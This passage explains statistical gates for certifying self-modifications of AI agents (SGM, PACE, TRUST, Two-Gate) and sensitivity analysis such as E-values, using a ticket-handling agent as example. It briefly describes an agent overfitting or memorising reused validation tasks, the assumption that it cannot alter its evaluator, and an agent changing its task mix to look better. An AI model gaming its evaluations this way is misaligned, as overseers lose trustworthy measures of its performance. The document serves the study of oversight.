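SGM's guarantee has a short proof. If an attempt's candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected value of each new X is zero or less, whatever happened on the earlier tasks, because the gate settled every detail before sampling them. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. Across the whole series of attempts, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one candidate is at most the sum of the probabilities for each attempt, which is at most the total of the allowances, δ. Attempts with a better candidate add nothing to this sum, because accepting such a candidate is not an error.

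The proof does not require the attempts to be independent. The agent may use every earlier result to design its tenth candidate, since the tenth test uses a new sample. If the scoring rule and the task distribution stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the incumbent's expected score never falls. The bound does not guarantee that the score ever rises, since a gate that rejected every candidate would satisfy it. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot alter the evaluator or the record of allowances.

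### What the bound buys in simulations

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a problem small enough for them to know the right answer to every decision. The task was to choose how many intervals to use in Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. They scored each of seven options, from 8 to 64 intervals, by the share of 36 curves on which its error stayed within a tolerance. Each run started at 16 intervals and received 40 proposals to move one or two places up or down the list of options.

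Every policy except the one that rejected all proposals first screened the candidate on eight paired tasks. The simplest policy accepted any candidate with a positive average on these tasks. The others then tested those candidates with a betting test that used up to 1,024 pairs. One of these policies gave each candidate its own 5% error allowance, while SGM divided a single 5% allowance among all the attempts in a run. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs at each tolerance.

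| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Paired tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% for each candidate | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% for each candidate | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
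| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

A standard way of dividing the allowance, which Wu and colleagues ran as a check, made exactly the same decisions as SGM.

At the looser tolerance, screening alone accepted a harmful change in more than three quarters of the runs. SGM made no errors in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%. But it needed almost nine times as many paired tasks as screening, and its final score was less than two points higher, probably because a later proposal could easily reverse a bad step. At the stricter tolerance, screening made no errors and the extra testing brought no benefit. At both tolerances, SGM did no better than giving each candidate its own 5% error allowance.

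A second set of simulations mixed improvements with useless and harmful proposals. Allowing a 5% error rate for each candidate led to a wrong acceptance in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, and SGM reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. Even under the 5% rule, harmful changes were accepted in at most one run in 2,000.

SGM also missed many improvements. In the setting where no proposal was worth more than ten points and earlier gains did not affect later proposals, an average run included almost 18 improvements. The 5% rule accepted 1.3 of them and SGM accepted 0.32, so SGM finished with about a quarter of the 5% rule's total gain. For an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, SGM's caution is not worth the lost improvements. It makes more sense where a single bad acceptance could do lasting damage.

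### How many tasks a gate needs

Wu and colleagues also analyse a simpler test, which makes it possible to calculate a sufficient number of tasks in advance. The test fixes the number of pairs, *n*, and accepts the candidate if its average gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). By Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes this test with probability at most α. A candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if

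n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose the ticket agent's owner sets the total error at 0.05, has reached the tenth attempt, and wants a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement. Then α is 0.05/110, and the square root of ln(1/α) is 2.77. With β at 0.1, the square root of ln(1/β) is 1.52. The square of their sum is about 18.4, and doubling it gives 36.8. Detecting a gain of ten percentage points therefore requires 36.8/0.1², or about 3,700 paired tasks. Detecting a gain of two points requires 36.8/0.02², or about 92,000.

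The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the size of the gain, because a gain one fifth as large requires 25 times as many. The shrinking allowance matters less, since the two gains would still require about 2,400 and 59,000 tasks on the first attempt. An agent that rewrites itself every 100 tickets could not supply 3,700 fresh tickets for each rewrite.

These numbers are sufficient for a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, but a betting test often needs far fewer tasks. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each difference lies between −1 and +1, so it allows for the two versions disagreeing on every task. In practice, two versions of the same agent usually succeed or fail on the same tasks. These ties leave the gambler's wealth unchanged, so they add no noise to the evidence. A betting test can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

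Suppose the new version resolves 12% of tickets that the old one does not, and fails on 2% that the old one resolves, for a gain of ten points. With the best betting fraction for these rates, about 0.71, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.04 per ticket and reaches the threshold of ln 2,200 after about 200 tickets on average. About 320 tickets are enough nine times in ten. If the shares are 6% and 4%, a gain of two points, the test needs about 3,800 tickets on average, and about 6,400 are enough nine times in ten. However, the owner does not know these shares in advance, and a poorly chosen betting fraction loses much of the advantage. In their second set of simulations, Wu and colleagues used a fixed fraction of 0.2, which was slightly too high for a ten-point gain because the two versions differed on every observation. The test then had only a 4.6% chance of accepting such a gain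 at the tenth attempt with 512 observations, while no valid test could have had more than a 14.6% chance under the same conditions.

Large samples are practical when evaluation takes little computing. Wu and colleagues showed this with an image classifier trained on 100 categories from the ImageNet collection. They trained copies at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and tested the best copy against its parent on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on development images, but in the test it alone was right on 401 draws and its parent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training.

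The demonstration covers only two decisions, and the simpler 5% rule would have led to the same ones. Wu and colleagues also do not count some of their older experiments as certified improvements. In one, 30 paired training runs on another image benchmark showed an average gain of 2.2 points, but the lower bound on the gain was far below zero.

### Testing each candidate separately

ZayxShawn proposes replacing the greedy rule with PACE, a gate that tests each candidate separately and limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% per candidate. PACE keeps a running score, called wealth, which starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 when only the candidate is right, halves it when only the incumbent is right, and ignores ties. The candidate is accepted if the score reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough.

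To check that PACE would accept a real improvement, ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction that a proposal could remove. PACE accepted the removal and nothing else, while 30% to 42% of the greedy rule's acceptances were useless or harmful. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations, because it stopped early when the evidence was clear. In a test with a milder instruction, PACE gained 14 of the 18 points that removing it was worth.

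The protection applies to each candidate separately, so if an agent tests a hundred useless candidates, PACE may accept up to five of them on average. The evidence is also limited to three small models in one family, which changed only their prompts, with three to five runs per setting.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds SGM's gate into SEA, a larger architecture for self-modifying agents. SEA's gate subtracts an allowance from the measured gain to account for how an edit changes the distribution on which the agent is judged. Sengupta does not prove that the combined method is safe. In live tests on SWE-bench Verified, SEA raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These results come from single runs and are not evidence about the gate, which Sengupta left out of the tests because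 it took too long.

### TRUST and the share of bad acceptances

A gate strict enough to accept almost no bad changes will also reject many good ones. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) therefore allow some bad changes but limit their share. Their gate, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates whose true score is at least ε below that of the version they replace. In the experiments, ε is ten percentage points and the limit, *q*, is 30%.

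TRUST allocates part of *q* to each test. With equal shares over 30 rounds, each test receives 0.01. A test's error allowance is its share multiplied by R + 1, where R is the number of updates accepted so far. The first test therefore has an allowance of 1% and needs a wealth of 100. After four acceptances, the allowance is 5% and a wealth of 20 is enough.

The tests can become more lenient because a single bad update matters less to the share once the agent has accepted several others. A bad candidate passes with probability at most α. If it passes, it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of bad updates, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1). The procedure counts exactly this amount against the limit *q* for each test. Since the total can never exceed *q*, the expected share of bad updates can't either.

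A language model reads each proposed change and the history of earlier ones, then assigns more of the budget to promising candidates. Its mistakes cannot invalidate the guarantee, because it sets each candidate's share before the validation results arrive and draws on the same budget. The evidence that it helps is weak. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.91% with it and 43.78% without it, each with a standard error of more than one point.

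Gao and colleagues compared five gates using two language models and three benchmarks, which covered question answering, numerical reasoning over text and programming. Each combination had five runs of 30 rounds of self-modification. They tested two versions of SGM, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other using a related Bernstein bound. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. An inferior update is any accepted update that failed to raise the score on 300 separate test examples.

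| Gate | Final gain, in points | Inferior updates among those accepted | Largest loss during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 2.77 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 0.05 |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior acceptances from 45.59% to 2.78% and had the highest average gain. However, it beat the greedy rule by only 1.2 points, which is about the size of the sampling error, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. The greedy rule accepted many bad updates, but it also accepted 38% to 60% of the good updates proposed, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. TRUST's clearest benefit over the greedy rule was steadier progress. PACE accepted an even smaller share of inferior updates than TRUST but gained about 2.4 points less.

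The two SGM versions accepted only three updates in all their runs. This does not show that limiting the chance of any error is unworkable, because the gates also differed in other ways. TRUST used a betting test and tolerated losses of up to ten points, while the SGM versions used fixed bounds. The Hoeffding version had at most 200 validation tasks, and with that many, even an error allowance of 2.5% requires an observed gain of more than 19 points. PACE used a betting test with no tolerance for losses and accepted far more updates than either SGM version, so the choice of test probably explains much of the difference.

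TRUST's guarantee is also far weaker than its results. It allows an expected 30% of accepted updates to lose ten points or more, and it does not limit smaller losses, so many of these could accumulate without violating it.

### Reused validation data

SGM's proof depends on new random draws for every attempt, but labelled tasks are expensive, and most agents reuse the same small set. An agent can learn from its earlier results on those tasks. For example, it might add a rule that fixes three particular validation tickets, or store their answers in its memory. It would then score better on those tickets than on ones it has not seen, even without cheating deliberately.

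TRUST draws its tasks from the same pool of 200 in every round and corrects for the effect of reusing them. It raises the threshold for the candidate's score by β times the probability that the next task has appeared before. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01. Differences between −1 and +1 are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so this β corresponds to two percentage points.

The guarantee then depends on an assumption about how much reusing tasks can make a bad candidate look better than it is. If the candidate's true loss is exactly ten points, its expected loss on reused tasks must be at least eight. The proof requires this to hold after every possible history of the run, not just on average. Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating β from data. An agent that memorised the answers to its validation tasks could easily break the assumption, and TRUST could not detect it.

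The correction seems to matter in practice. On one benchmark, the share of inferior updates was 23.33% with no correction, 10% with β at 0.01, and zero with β at 0.03. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that two points may be too little, because its selected agent scored 7.3 points higher on the tasks used for selection than on the full benchmark. That gap built up over a whole run and may partly reflect luck, so it is not a direct estimate of β.

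Wu and colleagues avoid the assumption by making a narrower claim. In their image experiment, the gate froze each candidate and then drew images at random from a fixed pool of about 50,000. Some images appeared in both tests, but the draws were independent of the candidate, so each test remained valid for accuracy on that pool. The tests do not certify accuracy on other images, and an agent that gradually learned the pool could pass them without improving elsewhere. ZayxShawn reuses a validation set of 40 problems and treats the effect of reuse over a whole run as an empirical question.

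A company with a steady supply of tickets can do better by testing both versions on tickets that arrived after it froze the candidate. The supply of new tickets then limits how often the agent can change.

### The Two-Gate rule and its ceiling

An average score can hide which tasks a rewrite has damaged, so Cai and colleagues examine failed and successful tasks separately. If Z is the incumbent's failure rate, then

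overall gain = contribution from failed tasks + (1 − Z) × average change on successful tasks

The contribution from failed tasks is already weighted by how common they are, but the average change on successful tasks is not. The earlier rewrite repaired 15 of 20 failed tickets, a contribution of 0.15, and broke 5 of 80 successful ones, an average change of −0.0625. Successful tickets make up 80% of the total, so the overall gain is 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.0625, or 0.10.

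Cai and colleagues propose a rule called Two-Gate. The first gate requires the estimated contribution from failures to be at least a threshold τ. The second requires the average size of the change on previously successful tasks, counting both gains and losses, to be at most δ, which here is a limit on change rather than SGM's total error. The rule also requires τ to exceed (1 − Z)δ by enough to cover the errors in all the estimates. A candidate that passes is then an improvement even if every permitted change on the successful tasks is a loss. If the estimates stay within their error bounds, the ticket agent's rewrite passes with δ at 0.10 and τ at 0.15, provided those errors reduce the gain by less than 0.07.

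The same caution creates a performance ceiling. As the agent improves, there are fewer failures left to repair and more successes that the rule must assume are at risk. The rule cannot validate any further improvement once the agent's expected score reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the errors of evaluation. If tickets simply succeed or fail and δ is 0.10, the ceiling is about 91% even with perfect measurement. At 90%, a rewrite would have to repair more than nine of every ten remaining failures, even if it broke nothing.

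Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the candidate's own estimated losses instead of the maximum permitted change. This rule can validate improvements above the Two-Gate ceiling, but ever smaller gains must still be distinguished from losses. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and at a fixed failure rate, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test runs that any reliable procedure needs. For their own rule, the sufficient sample sizes roughly quadruple.

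They also examined how often validation blocks useful changes, using DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems in Python. An agent with a fixed language model produced 96 outputs in each of three ways: independently, by revising drafts without knowing the results, and by revising them with feedback. The target was for failed tasks to contribute at least five points and for successful ones to change by at most 50% on average. The gate in this experiment accepted an output only if confidence bounds based on 48 validation tasks met both limits. It accepted 2 of the 96 independent outputs and none from the other two groups.

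Repeated runs on 56 separate tasks suggested that many more had met the target: 38.5% of the independent outputs, 26.0% of those revised without results and 34.4% of those revised with feedback. The estimates are rough, with an interval of 13.5% to 64.6% for the independent outputs. The target was also loose, because with a limit of 50% on changes to successful tasks, a five-point contribution guarantees an overall improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time.

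One rejected candidate improved overall performance on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 points at 95% confidence. In validation, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, almost three times the target. It was rejected because, with only 48 tasks, the lower bound on that estimate was 3.8 points, which was below the target.

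## Testing whether an unmeasured cause could explain an effect

A gate can compare two versions of an agent only while both still run and there are tasks for them to attempt, but questions about a modification often come up later. For example, a customer may ask in June whether rewriting its instructions in March improved the ticket agent. By then the agent has rewritten its instructions many more times, its memory has changed, the provider has withdrawn the underlying model, and engineers have fixed the bugs in the old tickets. The company can no longer replay the March tickets through both versions, so it must rely on its logs.

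An analyst can use the logs to compare tickets that are alike in every recorded respect, but cannot know whether the company recorded everything that matters. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the observed effect, and people who know the tickets then judge whether such a confounder is plausible. The analyst doesn't need access to the model, new tasks or a theory of what the confounder might be. The calculation also makes vague objections precise enough for others to check. For example, someone who suspects that the tickets got easier must now claim that they got easier by at least a certain amount.

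### Cornfield's argument about smoking

By the late 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make some people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Nobody could settle the question with an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke for decades.

In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered this objection by calculating how much more common a hidden trait would have to be among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer if smoking had no effect. The trait would have the most influence if only people with it ever got lung cancer. Each group's cancer rate would then be proportional to the share of its members with the trait, so if smokers' rate is nine times that of non-smokers, the trait would have to be nine times as common among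 smokers. If some people without the trait also got cancer, it would have to be more than nine times as common.

*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) credits this argument with helping to start the field, but notes that it covers only a single confounder that is either present or absent, assumes that the confounder and the exposure do not interact, and tests only whether the confounder could explain the entire association. Schlesselman later added a second condition, that the confounder must multiply the risk of the outcome by at least the observed ratio.

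The ticket agent failed on 20% of its tickets in the first month and 10% in the second, a ratio of 2. Cornfield's argument implies that a change in difficulty can explain this drop only if hard tickets were at least twice as common in the first month as in the second. Schlesselman's implies that the agent must also have been at least twice as likely to fail on hard tickets as on easy ones.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

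Starting in the 1980s, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed an approach for matched data. Suppose the company handled 400 tickets in each month, and an analyst pairs each ticket from the first month with one from the second that looks the same in the records. In 72 pairs only the new version resolved its ticket, and in 32 only the old version did. The analyst would expect these counts if the old version resolves 80% of tickets, the new version resolves 90%, and the matching does not help to predict the outcome. The other 296 pairs favour neither version because both tickets had the same outcome.

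If the rewrite made no difference to any ticket, and matched tickets were equally likely to have gone to either version, each of the 104 informative pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 72 or more heads would be less than one in ten thousand. But an unrecorded factor could have made the coin unfair. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest ratio by which two matched tickets could differ in their odds of having gone to the new version. A ticket's odds are its chance of going to the new version divided by its chance of going to the old one. Random assignment makes Γ equal to 1. If Γ is larger, the chance of heads is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

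The analyst raises Γ until chance could plausibly account for the result. Here, a coin that lands heads 61% of the time would produce 72 or more heads in about one trial in twenty. This corresponds to a Γ of about 1.56, so a hidden factor that shifted the odds by less than that could not make the result insignificant at the 5% level.

Γ describes how the hidden factor relates to the version in use, but does not explicitly refer to the factor's effect on the outcome (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019). Rosenbaum and Silber later re-expressed Γ in terms of both relationships under a particular model. The 2019 paper, *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, also notes that people often misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. If a factor raises the probability of exposure from 30% to 70%, the probability grows 2.33 times but the odds grow 5.4 times, so a reader who confuses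 the two will think the confounder is much stronger than it is.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele describe a hidden factor by two risk ratios. Applied to the ticket agent, the version link is the largest ratio by which any level of the factor is more common among the old version's tickets than the new version's. The outcome link is the largest ratio between the failure rates at any two levels of the factor, for tickets handled by the same version. Both apply to tickets that are alike in all recorded respects. The bounding factor combines them:

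B = (version link × outcome link) / (version link + outcome link − 1)

Confounding can inflate the observed ratio by at most B, so the true ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by B.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the rewrite has no effect, tickets with a hidden trait fail *b* times as often as the others, and the trait is *a* times as common in the first month. If a share *p* of the first month's tickets have the trait, the observed ratio of failure rates is

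[1 + p(b − 1)] / [1 + (p/a)(b − 1)]

This ratio grows with *p*, so it is largest when *p* is 1, meaning that every ticket in the first month has the trait. It then equals *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1), which is the bounding factor. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same bound holds for any number of hidden factors, with any number of levels, however they interact. As either link goes to infinity, the bound approaches the other link, which gives the conditions of Cornfield and Schlesselman.

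VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce this to one number by setting the two links equal. The E-value is the size that both links must then have for the bounding factor to reach the observed risk ratio, RR. Solving E²/(2E − 1) = RR gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for a ratio below 1 is calculated from the ratio's inverse. If one of an unmeasured cause's two links is smaller than the E-value, the cause can explain the effect only if the other link is larger than the E-value. This E-value is unrelated to the e-values behind e-processes, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares with other measures of evidence.

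VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the method with a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as babies fed only breast milk (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study adjusted for several social and medical factors but not for smoking. If smoking made these deaths four times as likely and was twice as common among the formula-feeding mothers, the bounding factor would be 1.6, and the ratio after adjusting for smoking would be at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.2, which means that a confounder would need to be associated with both formula feeding and death by risk ratios of 7.2 each to explain the whole association. Risk ratios of 3.0 each would be needed to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1.

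A result with a smaller p-value can be easier to explain away by an unmeasured cause. In another of their examples, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value was only 1.8. For ovarian cancer in mothers who had breastfed, the p-value was larger, at 0.006, yet the E-value was 3.4. The two measures can disagree because the p-value depends heavily on the size of the study, while the E-value of an estimate depends only on the size of the ratio.

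### The ticket agent's change in workload

In the earlier example of confounding, the rewrite had no effect. Hard tickets failed 35% of the time and easy ones 5%, and the overall failure rate halved only because hard tickets fell from half of all tickets to a sixth.

An analyst who did not know how difficult the tickets were would calculate an E-value from the two monthly rates. The E-value depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes.

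| | Counting failures | Counting successes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 20% and 10% | 80% and 90% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 1.125 |
| E-value | 3.41 | 1.50 |
| E-value for the nearer confidence limit, with 400 tickets a month | 2.16 | 1.31 |
| Version link of ticket difficulty | 3 | 1.67 |
| Outcome link of ticket difficulty | 7 | 1.46 |
| Bounding factor | 2.33 | 1.14 |

For failures, the version link is 3 because hard tickets fell from a half to a sixth of the total, and the outcome link is 7 because hard tickets fail 35% of the time and other tickets 5%. The bounding factor is 21/9, or 2.33, which is enough to explain away a ratio of 2 even though the version link is below the E-value of 3.41. With a version link of 3, an outcome link of 4 would have been enough. A reader who took 3.41 as a minimum for each link separately would wrongly have ruled out ticket difficulty as the explanation.

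The same hidden factor also explains the gain when the analyst counts successes, but its links are much smaller because 95% is only 1.46 times 65%. Both counts are valid, but each E-value is meaningful only when compared with links measured on the same scale. A company that wanted to look robust could report 3.41 and encourage readers to judge confounders by success rates. The odds ratio is 2.25 whichever outcome the analyst counts. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before calculating the E-value, which gives a third E-value of 2.37.

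Rosenbaum's method leads to the same warning. In this example, the odds that an easy ticket went to the new version were five times those for a hard ticket, far above the Γ of 1.56 that was enough to undermine the result.

Before-and-after comparisons are especially vulnerable to anything else that changed on the day of the rewrite. If the provider updated the language model that day, every ticket in the first month used the old model and none in the second month did, so the version link is infinite. The bounding factor then equals the outcome link, and the strength required to explain the whole gain falls from a ratio of 3.41 to 2, which a model update would reach by halving the failure rate. Adjusting for the model is also impossible, because the logs contain no tickets that combine the old instructions with the new model.

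Adjusting for more recorded variables can make bias from confounding worse. VanderWeele and colleagues give the example of an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through its influence on the exposure. If the company had introduced the rewrite on one server before another, and the servers were otherwise identical, the server would be an instrument, and adjusting for it could worsen an existing bias from ticket difficulty.

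### The robustness value

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes Cornfield-type analysis as best suited to outcomes with two values, compared as risk ratios. A company may also want to analyse costs, completion times or quality scores, usually by regression. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) introduced the robustness value for such regressions. The variables already in a regression leave some of the variation in the treatment and the outcome unexplained. The robustness value is the share of this remaining variation that unmeasured confounders would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to remove the estimated effect.

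The calculation needs only two numbers from an ordinary regression table. One is the t-statistic, *t*, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The other is the degrees of freedom, *df*, roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. With f² = t²/df, the robustness value is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The formula comes from the algebra of omitted variables. A confounder that explains a share *R* of the leftover variation in both the treatment and the outcome can shift the estimate by its standard error times √df × R/√(1 − R). The robustness value is the *R* at which this shift equals the estimate.

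With a t-statistic of 4 and 100 degrees of freedom, f² is 0.16 and the robustness value is 0.33. With the same t-statistic and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 0.04. Both results are highly significant, but a confounder that explained 4% of the leftover variation in both treatment and outcome would reduce the second estimated effect to zero. A large sample can produce a t-statistic of 4 from a very small effect, which matters for software agents because they can easily generate 10,000 log entries in a week.

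For the ticket agent, a regression of failure on version with 400 tickets a month also gives a t-statistic of about 4, and the robustness value is 0.13. Ticket difficulty explains 12.5% of the variation in which version handled a ticket and 14% of the leftover variation in failures. The first share is slightly below the robustness value and the second slightly above, and together they remove the entire effect. A weaker confounder that explained about 7% of the leftover variation in both version and failures could make the result statistically insignificant.

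Analysts need something to compare a robustness value with. Cinelli and Hazlett's method lets them use their knowledge of the subject to limit how strong the confounding could be. For instance, the company may be confident that no unrecorded factor matters more than the programming language of a ticket. If language explains 2% of the leftover variation in both version and failure, a confounder of similar strength could not account for the gain. This rules out confounding as the explanation only if the company's confidence is justified, and in the example above it would not be, because difficulty mattered far more than language.

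### The dispute over E-values

The E-value spread quickly through epidemiology and soon drew strong criticism. In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warn that calculating it automatically may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. They also argue that a high E-value may offer little assurance, because dozens of unknown confounders with modest links could together have very strong ones.

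In 2020, Sander Greenland raised the opposite concern, that a low E-value can make a sound study look weak. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) restates his argument. Unmeasured factors are often associated with strong factors that the study has already controlled for, such as age and sex, and controlling for those removes much of the bias. The critics agree that the E-value only transforms the risk ratio and contains no information about the actual confounders.

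Extending the ticket example shows that the two concerns are compatible. Suppose tickets can have ten independent, unrecorded traits, each of which multiplies the chance of failure by 1.2. Each trait is present in 55% of the first month's tickets and 45% of the second month's. Tickets with all ten traits fail 6.2 times as often as tickets with none, and they are 7.4 times as common in the first month as in the second. Both ratios are far above 3.41, and the bounding factor is 3.6. But tickets with all ten traits make up only a quarter of one percent of the first month's work. Together, the traits inflate the ratio of failure rates by just 20%, so they could not explain a ratio of 2.

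Sjölander and Greenland found the same pattern in records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They examined whether patients who had used certain anti-inflammatory drugs before their cancer diagnosis were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis afterwards. The records included 14 possible confounders, such as age, sex and type of cancer. For their simulation, Sjölander and Greenland assumed there were no others, so that adjusting for all 14 would give the true risk ratio, 1.15.

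With no adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. Yet the 14 confounders together had a link of 9.93 with drug use and 261 with psychiatric diagnosis. An analyst who knew these links could conclude only that the true ratio was at least 0.13, which is almost no information. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced the bias to less than 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70. It exceeded 1 only after adjustment for 11 of the 14. So the links can far exceed the E-value while the bias is negligible, and in that case the E-value, high or low, is not a good guide to the bias.

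Kaufman (2020) objects to combining the confounder's link with the exposure, its link with the outcome, and its prevalence into a single number. Prevalence can make a large difference. If hard tickets fell from 3% to 1% of the agent's work instead of from a half to a sixth, the links would still be 3 and 7 and the bounding factor would still be 2.33, but the failure rate would fall only from 5.9% to 5.3%. The robustness value partly avoids this problem, because a rare factor explains little variation. In this example, difficulty would explain only 0.5% of the variation in which version was in use.

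VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied to Ioannidis and colleagues in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*, and VanderWeele and colleagues defend the measure at length in their technical paper. They accept that the E-value is a transformation of the estimate but argue that it is useful because few people can work out in their heads how much confounding would be needed to explain away a result. For example, two studies might both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 in the first and 1.12 to 1.24 in the second. Most readers would treat them alike, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders strong enough to undermine the second result are considerably rarer.

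On the problem of many confounders, VanderWeele and colleagues reply that the links already refer to all the hidden factors together. If those factors together could plausibly raise the risk of the outcome fivefold, they suggest looking for better data. They also argue that extreme levels of a confounder usually matter little, because grouping similar levels can remove nearly all the bias. In one constructed example, a confounder has an infinite link with the exposure and a link of 55.6 with the outcome. After its levels are grouped into five, the links fall to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for the groups brings the estimate within 1% of the truth.

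Sjölander and Greenland accept that grouping makes the links smaller, but they doubt that anyone can guess how large the links would be if something nobody measured were grouped. They also reject the advice to abandon data when links of 5 are plausible, because the bias in such data may be small. The simulation supports this second objection, since adjusting for a handful of well-chosen variables gave nearly the right answer even though the links were far above 5.

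Evidence on how researchers use E-values favours the critics. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, surveyed 87 papers containing 516 E-values. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the E-value seems to have had little influence on their judgement. But the survey also supports having some routine check, because 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all, as VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) point out in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*.

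VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that researchers report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-values with how strongly the variables they measured are associated with the exposure and outcome. They set no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the outcome, the exposure and the variables already controlled for. Anyone who uses the E-value as a filter, as one audit of language-model agents did, therefore needs to justify their threshold.

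Both sides agree that the method works best when there is a single known confounder that the study did not measure. Ticket difficulty can be one. The company could ask engineers to grade a random sample of tickets from each month, without telling them which version handled each ticket. If the links estimated from the sample were close to 3 and 7, the company would know that difficulty could explain the gain. It could then grade the remaining tickets and compare the versions at equal difficulty. The E-value is much less useful if the users, the codebase and the underlying model all changed during the same period, as they often do over the life of an agent.

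### Selection, measurement and tasks that affect each other

VanderWeele and Ding caution that unmeasured confounding is only one source of bias, and that selection, measurement error and missing data need separate attention. Self-modifying agents can cause all of these by changing themselves.

Selection occurs when the logs cover only some of the relevant tasks. Suppose customers send 100 tickets each month, half of them hard, and in the second month the rewritten agent starts passing 40 of the 50 hard tickets to human engineers. If the log covers only tickets that the agent attempted, it contains 50 easy tickets and 10 hard ones for that month. The failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, as in the earlier example. But here the agent itself changed the mix, and an analyst who checked whether customers had sent easier tickets would find that they had not.

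The timing of a rewrite can also create an apparent gain. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is always 20%, and it rewrites its instructions after any week in which it fails on at least 15 of its 50 tickets. Its failure rate is then at least 30% in the week before each rewrite and averages 20% in the week after. The ratio of these rates is at least 1.5 and the E-value at least 2.37, even if every week's tickets are equally hard. Comparing the weeks after a rewrite with all earlier weeks, instead of only those that triggered rewrites, would remove most of this effect.

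Adjusting for a confounder can leave much of its bias in place if the confounder is measured with error. Suppose the company uses a language model to label the difficulty of all the old tickets, and it mislabels one in five of the hard tickets and one in five of the easy ones. In the example where the rewrite had no effect, the failure rate among tickets labelled hard still falls from 29% to 18%, because more of them are actually easy in the second month. Among tickets labelled easy, it falls from 11% to 6%. Because the new version appears better in both groups, an analyst who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that difficulty could not explain the gain.

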